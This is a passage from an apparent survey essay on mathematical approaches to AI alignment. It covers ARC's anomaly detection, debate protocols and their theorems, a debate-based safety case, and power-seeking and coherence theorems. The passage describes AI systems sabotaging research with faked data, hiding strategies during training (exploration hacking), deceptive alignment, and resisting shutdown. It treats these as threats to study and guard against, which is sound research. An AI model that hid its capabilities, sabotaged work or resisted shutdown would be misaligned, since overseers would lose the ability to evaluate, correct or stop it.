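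The rest of the programme is further from being testable. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem about finding structure in a network and passing it to an estimator, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag". He thinks the question of which behaviour to reward is the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC has also spent little time on real-world data, though he thinks that problem is now a series of bounded technical questions.

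The least developed part of ARC's programme is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which is also the part closest to the original ELK problem. It means detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, as when the video in the diamond example looks normal because there is a picture in front of the camera. Winer thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but he can't say how it would work. Although ARC can measure its progress on averages over random networks, nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture that could be proved or refuted.

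Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he divides its plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. His earlier estimate of 25–50% isn't directly comparable, because it had no deadline and was for finding a strategy that looked sound on paper. He now describes the work as a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

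## The checkable-premises view: reduce safety to a list that can be tested

Christiano has stated his bet at ARC precisely enough that he could lose it. Some researchers want theorems to make claims about safety testable in the same way. "Training will make this AI honest" is too vague to test, but a theorem might show that it follows from a few narrower claims that experimenters could test, for example that the people marking the AI's answers make few systematic errors. On this view, a theorem is good if its premises are few and an experiment could show any of them to be false. These premises mostly describe how people train the AI, whereas the stated premises in the guarantee view describe the world it acts on.

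The best-developed example is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Since 2018, theorists have proved a series of theorems about it, each time trying to remove a premise that looked false in the previous version.

### Debate with perfect players

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI on questions whose answers people can't check unaided by having two AIs debate before a judge. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has no answer. The judge hears only the single line of argument the debaters think decisive, instead of everything relevant to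 both places. Training rewards the winner, and the hope is that lying becomes a losing strategy because it gives the opponent something to expose.

The theorem uses terms from computational complexity, which classifies questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with their length. A *polynomial-time* judge does work that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. Alone, she can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI gives her an answer with supporting evidence, she can also answer those in NP, where a right answer is easy to check once found. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play lets her answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One such question is how to play a turn-limited game of Go perfectly.

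One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The judge asks her to split the total, and she says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the second figure is wrong and picks it. Alice splits the three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks the second range. She then claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob picks 15–16, and Alice has to say that either 15 or 16 is prime, which the judge can check herself. Counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take about a hundred rounds like these, and the judge would still do nothing harder than add and test whether one number is prime.

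The theorem assumes that the judge follows her instructions without error and that both players play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to count the primes in each half until he finds the one Alice lied about. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". They say that debate also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. They hope that ordinary training can find the best strategies, and that AI trained by debate will be about as capable as AI trained without safety measures. The original paper already contained a short list of premises for experimenters to test.

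Their experiment tested only a small part of it. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and chose six pixels to reveal to the judge, a simple image classifier. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate between an honest program and a liar. The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer. The programs chose pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations, with full access to the judge. That comes close to perfect play, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would produce programs that play this well.

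### A lie that nobody can locate

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way for the dishonest side to win a debate, which had emerged unplanned in their experiments with human debaters. The dishonest debater makes an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find, even if both know it is there.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with another example about primes. Let x be the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors, and much of modern encryption depends on that. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that she is lying about some range but not which. If he guesses, she divides the range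 he picks into ten more. He would have to guess right about 300 times in a row to expose her. Otherwise the debate ends at a number that doesn't divide x, and the judge sides with Alice.

Changing the rule so that Alice loses whenever Bob can't find a flaw doesn't help. An honest Alice may have a long, correct argument, and Bob won't find a flaw in that either. Unless the judge can tell the two cases apart, she has to accept both arguments or reject both.

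The 2018 theorem is still correct, because Bob would factor x if he had unlimited computing power. But debaters' computing power will always be limited, and within those limits it is not always harder to lie than to refute a lie. The theorists named the claim they were relying on, and people testing debate found cases in which it failed, which is roughly how the view is supposed to work.

### Limiting the honest side's work

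*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaced perfect play with a limit on how much work the honest debater must do. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of her reasoning, the other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of each debater, which must answer consistently without seeing each other's answers. If the full reasoning takes T steps, the honest side needs work proportional to about T log T, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because a debater who can check every step can find any false one.

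Human judgements are uncertain, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a second version in which each judgement is a probability. Suppose a researcher wants to combine all the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and says that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three-quarters.

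This version needs a further premise. If every judgement's probability shifts by a small amount δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by no more than K × δ, for some modest number K. A plan that fails if any one of 1,000 judgements goes wrong has a K of about 1,000. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, so such a plan would need about a million times as many as a plan with a K of 1. The "constant" can be very large even when K is 1, since the printed protocol then has the judge sample a disputed judgement about 20 million times. A more careful analysis could presumably reduce that number, and the constants differ in a version of the proof that the team checked in Lean.

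The most limiting premise is that Alice can write out a complete argument that people could check, given enough time. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works. This loses the main attraction of the original proposal, that debaters could go straight to the disputed point. A powerful AI may also know things for which no complete argument of manageable length exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore asked for a protocol that needs no full transcript but still gives the honest side an efficient strategy.

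### Asking for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. At the last level, the human judge decides. Alice gets a reward proportional to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and a penalty if she is wrong.

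Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that one deserves a higher probability, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She no longer gains anything by hiding the flaw from everybody, because Bob can win without finding it.

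The difficulty now falls on the honest debater. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, Alice knows it, and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can insist that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He can then claim to be certain that her conclusion is false, though the probability he gives each subclaim is off by only 0.1. His penalty is small for such a large lie, and he can make it smaller still by doing the same at the next level.

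Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. The fewer wrong subclaims it takes to overturn the conclusion, the higher ρ is. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. The claim that most studies support a drug, when eight out of twelve do, has a ρ of 4. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and if those two are picked at random, each of the eight is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is certainly wrong.

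The theorem has two halves. If Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can guarantee herself a minimum average reward against any Bob. For any strategy Alice uses, there is also a Bob who needs not too much more computation than she does and keeps her average reward close to that minimum multiplied by how often she is right. Alice therefore does best by being right. Only the first half requires stability. The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments, which makes debate less useful but doesn't reward lying.

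A corollary states how often Alice will be right once training has settled. For arguments three levels deep with a ρ of 4, it guarantees that she answers at least 95% of questions correctly only if her arguments are stable and she knows the answers in all but one case in 25,600. Confirming this by sampling, with 95% confidence, would take about 77,000 debates in a row without an exception. The tester would also have to know the right answer to every subclaim in each debate, and people use debate because they don't know those answers. The proof's requirement may be stricter than necessary, but nobody has shown that it is.

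The proof also doesn't show how to train Bob, only that a small enough Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, since it requires the answers in advance.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the work in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In reply, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020, and that its stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She had always seen the problem as how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the new protocol rejects both. Irving agreed with her assessment. He and Brown-Cohen had written that they hadn't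 settled whether most questions have stable arguments.

They do show that an argument with enough independent evidence has a stable version. If three independent sources are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three copied the same original, the majority is right only 90% of the time. The premise for experimenters to test is therefore that a judge can tell whether three pieces of evidence are really independent.

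The first definition of stability was also wrong. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, and the corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who had joined the paper found the mistake and repaired the proof. Anyone who had tested the original condition on real debates before the revision would have been testing the wrong condition.

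### The debate safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each premise, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases, or something similar, for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), working mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. The outline shows what a developer would have to establish besides the theorem.

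Their imaginary system does AI research for the company that built it. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked data or hidden bugs. They argue that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, that playing well means mostly giving correct answers, that this will remain true when the system is in use, and that a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster.

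Each of these claims rests on others. The theorem, or a better one, would show that debate rewards the answers people would reach if they could follow every branch of the argument. These are the main premises it leaves open:

| Premise | Evidence that Buhl and colleagues propose | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has converged | Further training brings little improvement | It may have settled on poor strategies |
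| The debaters haven't avoided strategies that would have earned more | "Exploration guarantees" | Nobody knows how to get them |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates, compared with known answers where there are any | Unknown biases where there are none |
| The AI that stands in for the judges copies them faithfully | Tests showing that it isn't capable of scheming | May not work for more capable models |
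| Arguments are stable | None; they leave the box blank | When stability holds in practice |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | An analysis of what sabotage would require | Slow sabotage across many papers |

The premise about avoided strategies concerns *exploration hacking*. A model could keep people from hearing a certain counterargument by not using it during training, so that training never rewards it. The debate would then look settled even though a better strategy existed. Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other checks, freezing Alice and training Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the earlier training had found the best play. They call the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap.

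Buhl and colleagues support the last premise by counting errors, treating each one as the most harmful action available. If the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 1% are wrong, it can take up to ten harmful ones. If effective sabotage needs 30, the system would have to coordinate across three runs, which the company tries to prevent by resetting the data centre. The calculation fails wherever a single error could be catastrophic, which Buhl and colleagues say is probably true of the most dangerous systems. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

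### Testing the list

Experiments have tested these premises unevenly. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, for example when only they can read the passage. So far this hasn't carried over to debates where the judge has the same information but is less capable, which is closer to the situation that worries alignment researchers. Most of the experiments used a single reading-comprehension dataset and short debates. Irving wrote in 2025 that studies since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted fewer, deeper debates with well-trained judges, and wanted success to mean that the judge reaches the right answer with very high reliability, which is a stricter standard than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

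It also matters which use of debate an experiment tests. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy from a check that catches a finished model saying something false. A debate between two finished models can help a judge catch errors without showing whether training on debates would make either model honest. The safety case depends on the training, and as late as July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues described the central empirical question as how to build their protocol into training experiments.

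The premise about judges has attracted more direct attention. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, uses prompts that fix a debater's evidence and conclusion while a separate plan controls the style. If judges change their verdict when only the style changes, the facts can't be the reason. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long training run, but judges biased towards a certain style would reward it every time. When a commenter asked Irving about judges who always believe cheerful claims, he agreed that such a bias could defeat the method before the protocol mattered. He added that "people love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes, and several organisations plan to have AI do safety research under this sort of oversight.

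UK AISI's research agenda turns other premises into questions for theorists. Its *Learning Theory* asks whether theory can detect that a model has settled at a local minimum, and whether some learning rate guarantees that debate training converges on honesty. Since the theorems allow a small share of errors, it also asks how to keep that share small after deployment and how to limit what a system can do when it errs. It also calls for a catalogue of the differences between real training and theorists' models, with reasonable assurance that each difference is either understood or harmless. Kosoy's plan has a similar stage, in which engineers track every gap between model and reality.

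Some of the people behind this work have since left AISI. By the end of June 2026, when Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving had co-founded a non-profit called Resolution with colleagues from AISI and from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how networks learn. Resolution plans to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It expects to gain some confidence even where the assumptions don't strictly hold. One of its priorities is "reachable equilibria", since debate is useless if practical training never reaches its safe outcomes.

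### Ranking approaches by their assumptions

If every alignment approach came with a list of premises, researchers could compare the lists. One proposal, from an online discussion of proof assistants, is a table with a row for each approach and a column for each assumption. Researchers would rank the approaches by how well grounded their assumptions are overall. They would make progress by revising a proof to replace a broad assumption with a better-supported one. The proposer's example of a broad assumption was that models trained only to predict data never behave strategically. This assumption is almost certainly unjustifiable, but it could be a starting point for reasoning about other schemes.

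Debate shows how the table would work. The 2018 theorem assumes perfect players, which is false of any real system. The 2023 theorem instead assumes a complete argument that people could check, and the 2025 theorem assumes a stable argument whose parts the AI can answer. Each change is an improvement in the proposer's sense, though the last two premises are hard to rank. A mathematical proof meets the 2023 condition but usually not the 2025 one, while a conclusion drawn from many noisy experiments may meet only the 2025 condition.

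How the scores are combined also matters, because averaging them can rank approaches in the wrong order. Suppose one approach has ten independent premises, nine of them 99% likely to be true and one 10% likely. Their average is 90%, but the chance that all ten are true is about 9%. Another approach with three independent premises, each 80% likely, has a lower average but a 51% chance that all three are true.

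Another participant in the discussion objected that most work in a young field happens before anybody has stated its assumptions, and that researchers can't use formal methods to question an assumption once it is in the proof. In debate, for example, a commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows, which is plausible if they are copies of one model but not if she is the stronger model. The mathematics did include this premise, as a set of functions that both players can use, but Irving conceded that the authors hadn't spelled it out because they had taken it for granted for years. Somebody filling in a column of the table from the prose could easily have left the premise out.

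### When the hardest premise is on the list

Critics can object that a long list of premises makes the work look more evenly spread than it is. A safety case with nine well-supported premises and one unsupported premise seems nearly finished. But if the unsupported premise is "the model has not been hiding its best strategies from us", supporting it may be most of the original problem. The theorem would then have moved the difficulty into a premise, which is the same objection that critics of the guarantee view make about world models.

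Defenders can reply that the list at least shows where the difficulty now lies. Buhl and colleagues leave boxes blank, name the missing exploration guarantees and expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts. They also argue that the new problem is easier to work on, because "scheming" is hard to define, whereas a model either could or could not have earned substantially more reward than it did. This is a gain because researchers can agree on what would count as an answer before they have one.

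The reply is weaker for premises that are hard to test experimentally. A model that hides strategies in training will probably also hide them in a test, so Buhl and colleagues expect to need new ways of looking inside it. Judges' errors can be measured in mathematics, where answers are known, but people want debate mainly for questions without known answers. The sketch also needs the premise that it has overlooked no other important problem, and the evidence for that is a thorough attempt to find one. For that premise, the method relies on the same search for failures as Christiano's.

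On this view, a theorist can move on from a theorem once experimenters could test each of its premises. Work then moves to the premise with the least support, and if that premise fails, the theorist designs a new protocol that doesn't need it. A developer can stop only when there is good evidence for every item on the list. The theorist's rule requires only that the tests be possible, so a theorem can meet it even if nobody has tested its most important premise. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed the question of when stability holds in real debates as open.

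## The sceptical view: theorems about ideal agents say little about trained systems

Experimenters can at least try to measure whether the arguments in a real debate are stable. It is less clear how they could measure whether a trained network has a utility function or picks the action with the highest expected value. Sceptics therefore doubt that we can learn much about the systems companies train from theorems about ideal agents.

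Few sceptics object to mathematics itself. Rohin Shah, who questioned Christiano about his failure stories, says he is arguing against theoretical guarantees of safety, not theory in general. He co-authored the first paper on the power-seeking theorems, which are a good test of the sceptics' case.

### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo coined the term *realism about rationality* for the view that sceptics reject. Realists expect intelligence to resemble momentum, while sceptics expect it to resemble evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity for both planets and tennis balls, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is roughly an organism's expected number of descendants. Biologists need the concept, but they can't calculate an animal's fitness from a short list of traits, because it depends on the animal's whole body and environment. Ngo leaned towards the fitness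 comparison because reasoning looks messy in humans, animals and neural networks. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, participants in this debate also disagree about what the disagreement is.

Kosoy replied that a class of things can have a simple theory even if each member is complicated. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but physics can explain which coastlines are possible on a planet and which are likely. She wants a similar theory of minds. But the comparison also supports the sceptics, because a developer needs to know about one particular network, just as a captain entering a harbour needs a chart of one particular coast.

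Ngo later restated his doubt by comparing rationality to fitness. One animal can be fitter than another, but a "perfectly fit" animal, which would presumably live forever and have infinitely many offspring, makes no sense. "Perfectly rational" may make no sense either. In that case, theorems about ideal agents describe a limit that doesn't exist, and researchers would learn more by studying how intelligence works in the cases they have. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, partly agreed that his field may have overemphasized the limit. But he rejected logical induction as an example, because its purpose was to describe reasoners with limited computing power that improve over time.

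Ngo has since changed his mind, and now endorses something very close to the realism he was criticising.

### How many layers a theory can carry

Shah's version of the argument, which doesn't depend on whether rationality is "real", starts from the way people build complicated things in layers. Someone who adds two numbers in Python can ignore how the machine stores them, but in C the programmer has to remember that a large enough sum will overflow. If every layer had many such exceptions, nobody could keep track of them all or build something as complicated as a search engine.

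Suppose each part of a machine relies on a theory 100 times, and the theory is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, a part works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a machine made of 100 such parts will almost never work. If the theory is wrong only once in a billion times, each part fails about once in ten million times and the whole machine about once in 100,000. A theory therefore has to be very precise to support many further layers.

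Shah accepts that imprecise theories are useful for questions close to them, as when natural selection explains why overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. But he thinks theories of rationality will stay imprecise and are at least two layers away from a real AI system, because they would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce the system. He holds both views with weak confidence.

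Daniel Filan offered political liberalism and management theory as counterexamples. Both are vague, yet people have used them to design governments and to make companies more productive. Shah counted these uses as one layer above the theory. Filan also pointed out that a computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers made the layers above allow for such failures. This is a good reply if the theory comes with error bars, since a designer has to know how much failure to allow for. Shah would be surprised to see tight error bars. To his knowledge, theories of how well neural networks generalise don't provide them for the networks that matter.

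Demski answered that the security mindset needs a few very likely premises, not a theory that predicts everything. Shah replied that those premises still have to be about the system people build, and that an imprecise theory makes them hard even to state.

By the end, the two were closer than they had expected. Both doubted that a theory of rationality would arrive in time to affect real systems. Demski worked on one anyway because he thought the prospects without it were so bad. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how dangerous ordinary methods are, and no theorem about ideal agents will settle that.

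### The bridge that resonates

In an exchange with Kosoy, Shah described a designer who assumes that the force on a bridge will never exceed some value K, proves that the bridge will stand, and then sees it collapse because of resonance. The designer had allowed for wind and cars but had never thought of small pushes arriving in rhythm. Shah concluded that it is very hard to find assumptions that hold in a complicated environment.

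Kosoy drew the opposite lesson, that a theory can reveal failures nobody has listed, which neither a failure story nor a test plan does reliably. Resonance follows from the equation of motion for anything that swings, so a designer who uses that equation will find it without having to think of it first. If a steady push moves a lightly damped bridge by 1 cm, the same push repeated at the bridge's natural frequency can eventually move it by 50 cm, and the designer can calculate that number from the equation.

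Shah and Kosoy are each right about their own designer. Shah's designer used a model of a bridge standing still, and Kosoy's used one that allowed for movement. Engineers know which equation to use because physicists have studied motion for centuries. AI researchers don't yet know the corresponding equation for a trained network, so they are more likely to be in the position of Shah's designer.

Shah and Kosoy also disagreed about which assumptions a theorist can use. Shah thought it was fairly safe to assume that a person who thinks about a question for a day won't cause a disaster. But a theorem about a neural network has to be stated in terms of weights and inputs, and this assumption isn't. Kosoy would treat the person as a mathematical function and assume that it belongs to a class of functions the network can learn. Shah expected to find at least one assumption of that sort implausible.

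### One exit or three

Many people suspect that almost any ambitious AI would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Others reply that this just projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Suppose an agent has two possible actions. The first leads to a single end state, where it stays forever. The second leads to a hub, from which it can choose any of three other end states. The rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent cares only about long-run reward, so it heads for the best end state. By symmetry, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes to the hub with probability 3/4.

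The hub also gives it more power, which Turner and colleagues define roughly as the average reward that the best plan from a position would earn across many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single end state gives an average reward of 1/2, while the best of three gives 3/4.

If one end state is "switched off" and the others are things the agent could do while running, most reward functions favour staying on. This result comes from counting end states and doesn't assume that the agent fears death or wants power.

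The general theorem replaces end states with long-run outcomes, each of which records the share of its time that the agent ends up spending in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of outcomes that the agent can reach. The theorem's symmetry condition is that D contains a copy of D′, meaning that somebody could turn every outcome in D′ into one in D just by swapping the labels of pairs of states. The outcomes in D and D′ must also share no states with any other outcome that could be the unique best. Now take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Then

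(number of arrangements in which D beats D′) ≥ (number in which D′ beats D).

In the example, let the four rewards be 10, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to arrange them. The 10 is at the single end state in 6 arrangements and beyond the hub in 18. In the paper, "most reward functions" means a majority of such rearrangements. If the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, every arrangement is equally likely, so whatever holds in most arrangements is also more likely than not.

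The theorem holds only for a patient agent. An agent that counts only the reward in the next state would compare the single end state with the hub itself, and choose the hub half the time. Turner and colleagues also construct a small environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal with probability only 1/3.

### From the hub to a trained network

Applying the theorem by Turner and colleagues to a real system requires assuming that training produces optimal policies. They conceded that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world, a case the theorem doesn't cover. They still expected the main conclusions to carry over.

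The other claim is that the goals training produces resemble random draws. The paper acknowledges that developers don't pick rewards at random, and this can matter far more than the number of outcomes. Suppose there are a million outcomes beyond the hub instead of three. With random rewards, the agent avoids the off state 99.9999% of the time. But if training makes "switch off when asked" the best outcome in 95% of cases, and the reward is random in the rest, the agent avoids the off state in only 5% of cases, or 3.75% with three outcomes. How often the agent avoids the off state then depends almost entirely on the 95% figure, which has to come from evidence about training.

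A 5% chance of an AI that resists shutdown would still be alarming. Turner and colleagues also warn that designers may find it hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a separate premise that their theorem doesn't support.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If they distinguish three kinds of "off" by what is left on the screen, each side has three end states and the probability falls to 1/2. Defenders can fairly reply that in any realistic description, a running machine can bring about far more outcomes than one that is off, but then the conclusion depends on a judgement about which descriptions are realistic.

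*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a choice. Such a procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it chooses from the first set, rearranging the setting would make it choose from the second. If there are n such rearrangements, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. In the hub example, swapping the single end state's reward with any of the other three gives n = 3, and so the full ratio of 18 to 6.

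Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man, with three possible outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple.

| How the choice is made | How often he survives | Retargetable from death to fruit? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the outcome with the highest utility | In 4 of the 6 arrangements of three different utilities | Yes |
| Pick an outcome at random | With probability 2/3, whatever the utilities | Yes |
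| Read a number from 1 to 6, and die only if it is 1 | For 5 of the 6 numbers | Yes |
| Always die | Never | No |

The second and third rows involve no intelligence, so the theorem applies to much more than intelligent planners. It also covers some real learning algorithms. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, the algorithm DQN doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room under the rewards that Turner and Tadepalli consider, so nobody can retarget it to leave. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better and probably is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that retargetability is part of what makes an algorithm impressive, and that better training methods will therefore produce more power-seeking.

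But the theorem's prediction depends on whether the procedure attaches rewards to outcomes or to actions. Suppose that the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless he climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible actions. If rewards attach to outcomes, he survives under most settings, because he can reach more outcomes by staying alive. If they attach to actions, he dies under four settings in five. Anyone who applies the theorem to a language model has to know which case is closer, and they can't learn that from the theorem.

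Dropping the optimality assumption also leaves the other premise in place. The theorem still counts possible settings, but people choose the settings, so the count doesn't tell us how often a given kind will occur. Similarly, drivers rarely end up in a ditch, even though most ways of turning a steering wheel would put them there.

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher, argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. He later remarks that an agent may have several goals, some of which count against resisting shutdown. This is relevant to the premise about random draws, because developers try to instil goals such as respect for people's wishes.

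Turner has become one of the critics. In an interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), he was already using the theorem to argue that maximising an objective is an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing aligned AI. A footnote in the 2022 paper adds that a reward function doesn't necessarily describe a trained agent's goals. During training, reward changes the network's weights, and the resulting network may have a different goal or no particular goal. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He still likes the 2022 paper, which he thinks has a chance of applying to realistic agents.

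Neither paper claims to prove that advanced AI will seek power. The first showed that the worry doesn't have to come from projecting human ambition onto machines, and one alignment researcher found it a better introduction for machine-learning colleagues than the earlier informal essays. Using it to forecast how trained systems will behave requires two premises about training that nobody has established.

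### What coherence theorems leave open

Some theorists defend the idealised agent by arguing that any sufficiently capable AI will come to resemble it, because an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will throw away things it values. They usually cite a group of results known as *coherence theorems*.

The simplest case is persuasive. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each improvement. It starts with an apple, pays to swap it for a cherry, pays to swap that for a banana, and pays again to get its apple back. It now has what it started with, minus three cents. An agent can avoid this trap by having preferences that don't form a cycle.

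The best-known theorem in the group, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. One is that the preferences contain no such circles. Another, *completeness*, is that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

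Elliott Thornley, who proved the theorem about shutdown buttons, argues that neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor any other in the group supports the conclusion people draw from it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent meets their conditions, but not that an agent that violates them will end up with something worse than it could have had.

He considers completeness the easiest condition to do without. An agent might prefer a job in Paris to the same job with $100 less pay, but have no preference between either of these and a job in Tokyo. This isn't indifference, because if the agent considered Tokyo exactly as good as each Paris job, it would consider the two Paris jobs equally good. So no single utility function can represent these preferences.

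The agent can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. Without this rule, it might swap the better-paid Paris job for Tokyo and then Tokyo for the worse-paid Paris job. With the rule, it refuses the second swap and keeps Tokyo. It never ends up with a worse option than it could have had, even though it isn't an expected-utility maximiser. This matters to Thornley in practice because he has proposed using gaps of this kind to build agents that don't resist shutdown.

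Defenders of the usual conclusion can reply that such an agent would have reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Suppose it judges everything by two measures and accepts a trade only if neither gets worse. A coin toss will decide which of two trades it is offered. One adds 10 to the first measure and subtracts 1 from the second, and the other subtracts 1 from the first and adds 10 to the second. The agent will refuse either trade and gain nothing. If it commits before the toss to accept whichever trade it is offered, each measure rises by 4.5 on average. The agent therefore does better by its own standards if it behaves as if it were maximising the sum of the two measures.

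This reply is serious because training might exert the same pressure. But the agent has to foresee the trades and be able to bind itself. The right weights for the two measures may also differ between sets of trades, so the argument doesn't show that the agent will settle on a single lasting goal.

Shah separately objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that spins on the spot forever maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it spins and 0 to all others. To conclude that an AI will gather resources or avoid shutdown, a theorist has to add the assumption that its utility depends on something like the state of the world in ten years' time. That assumption is a claim about what training produces and needs separate evidence.

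People don't meet the theorems' conditions either. Their choices depend on their past, they can't rank some options, and their tastes change. Some still seek power, so showing that an AI doesn't meet the conditions wouldn't show that it is safe.

### More trials or better theory

If theorems about ideal agents have little bearing on trained systems, researchers need another way to learn about those systems. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports that Shah has more faith than MIRI that AI researchers will fix problems as they come up, and less faith that anyone can write proofs of safety.

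Practice has often come before theory. People gambled for thousands of years before anyone worked out probability theory, and central banks are centuries older than macroeconomics. Kosoy herself notes that people built cannons before Newton's mechanics and engines before thermodynamics. But she takes these cases to show that trial and error can work, not that it is the only method that can.

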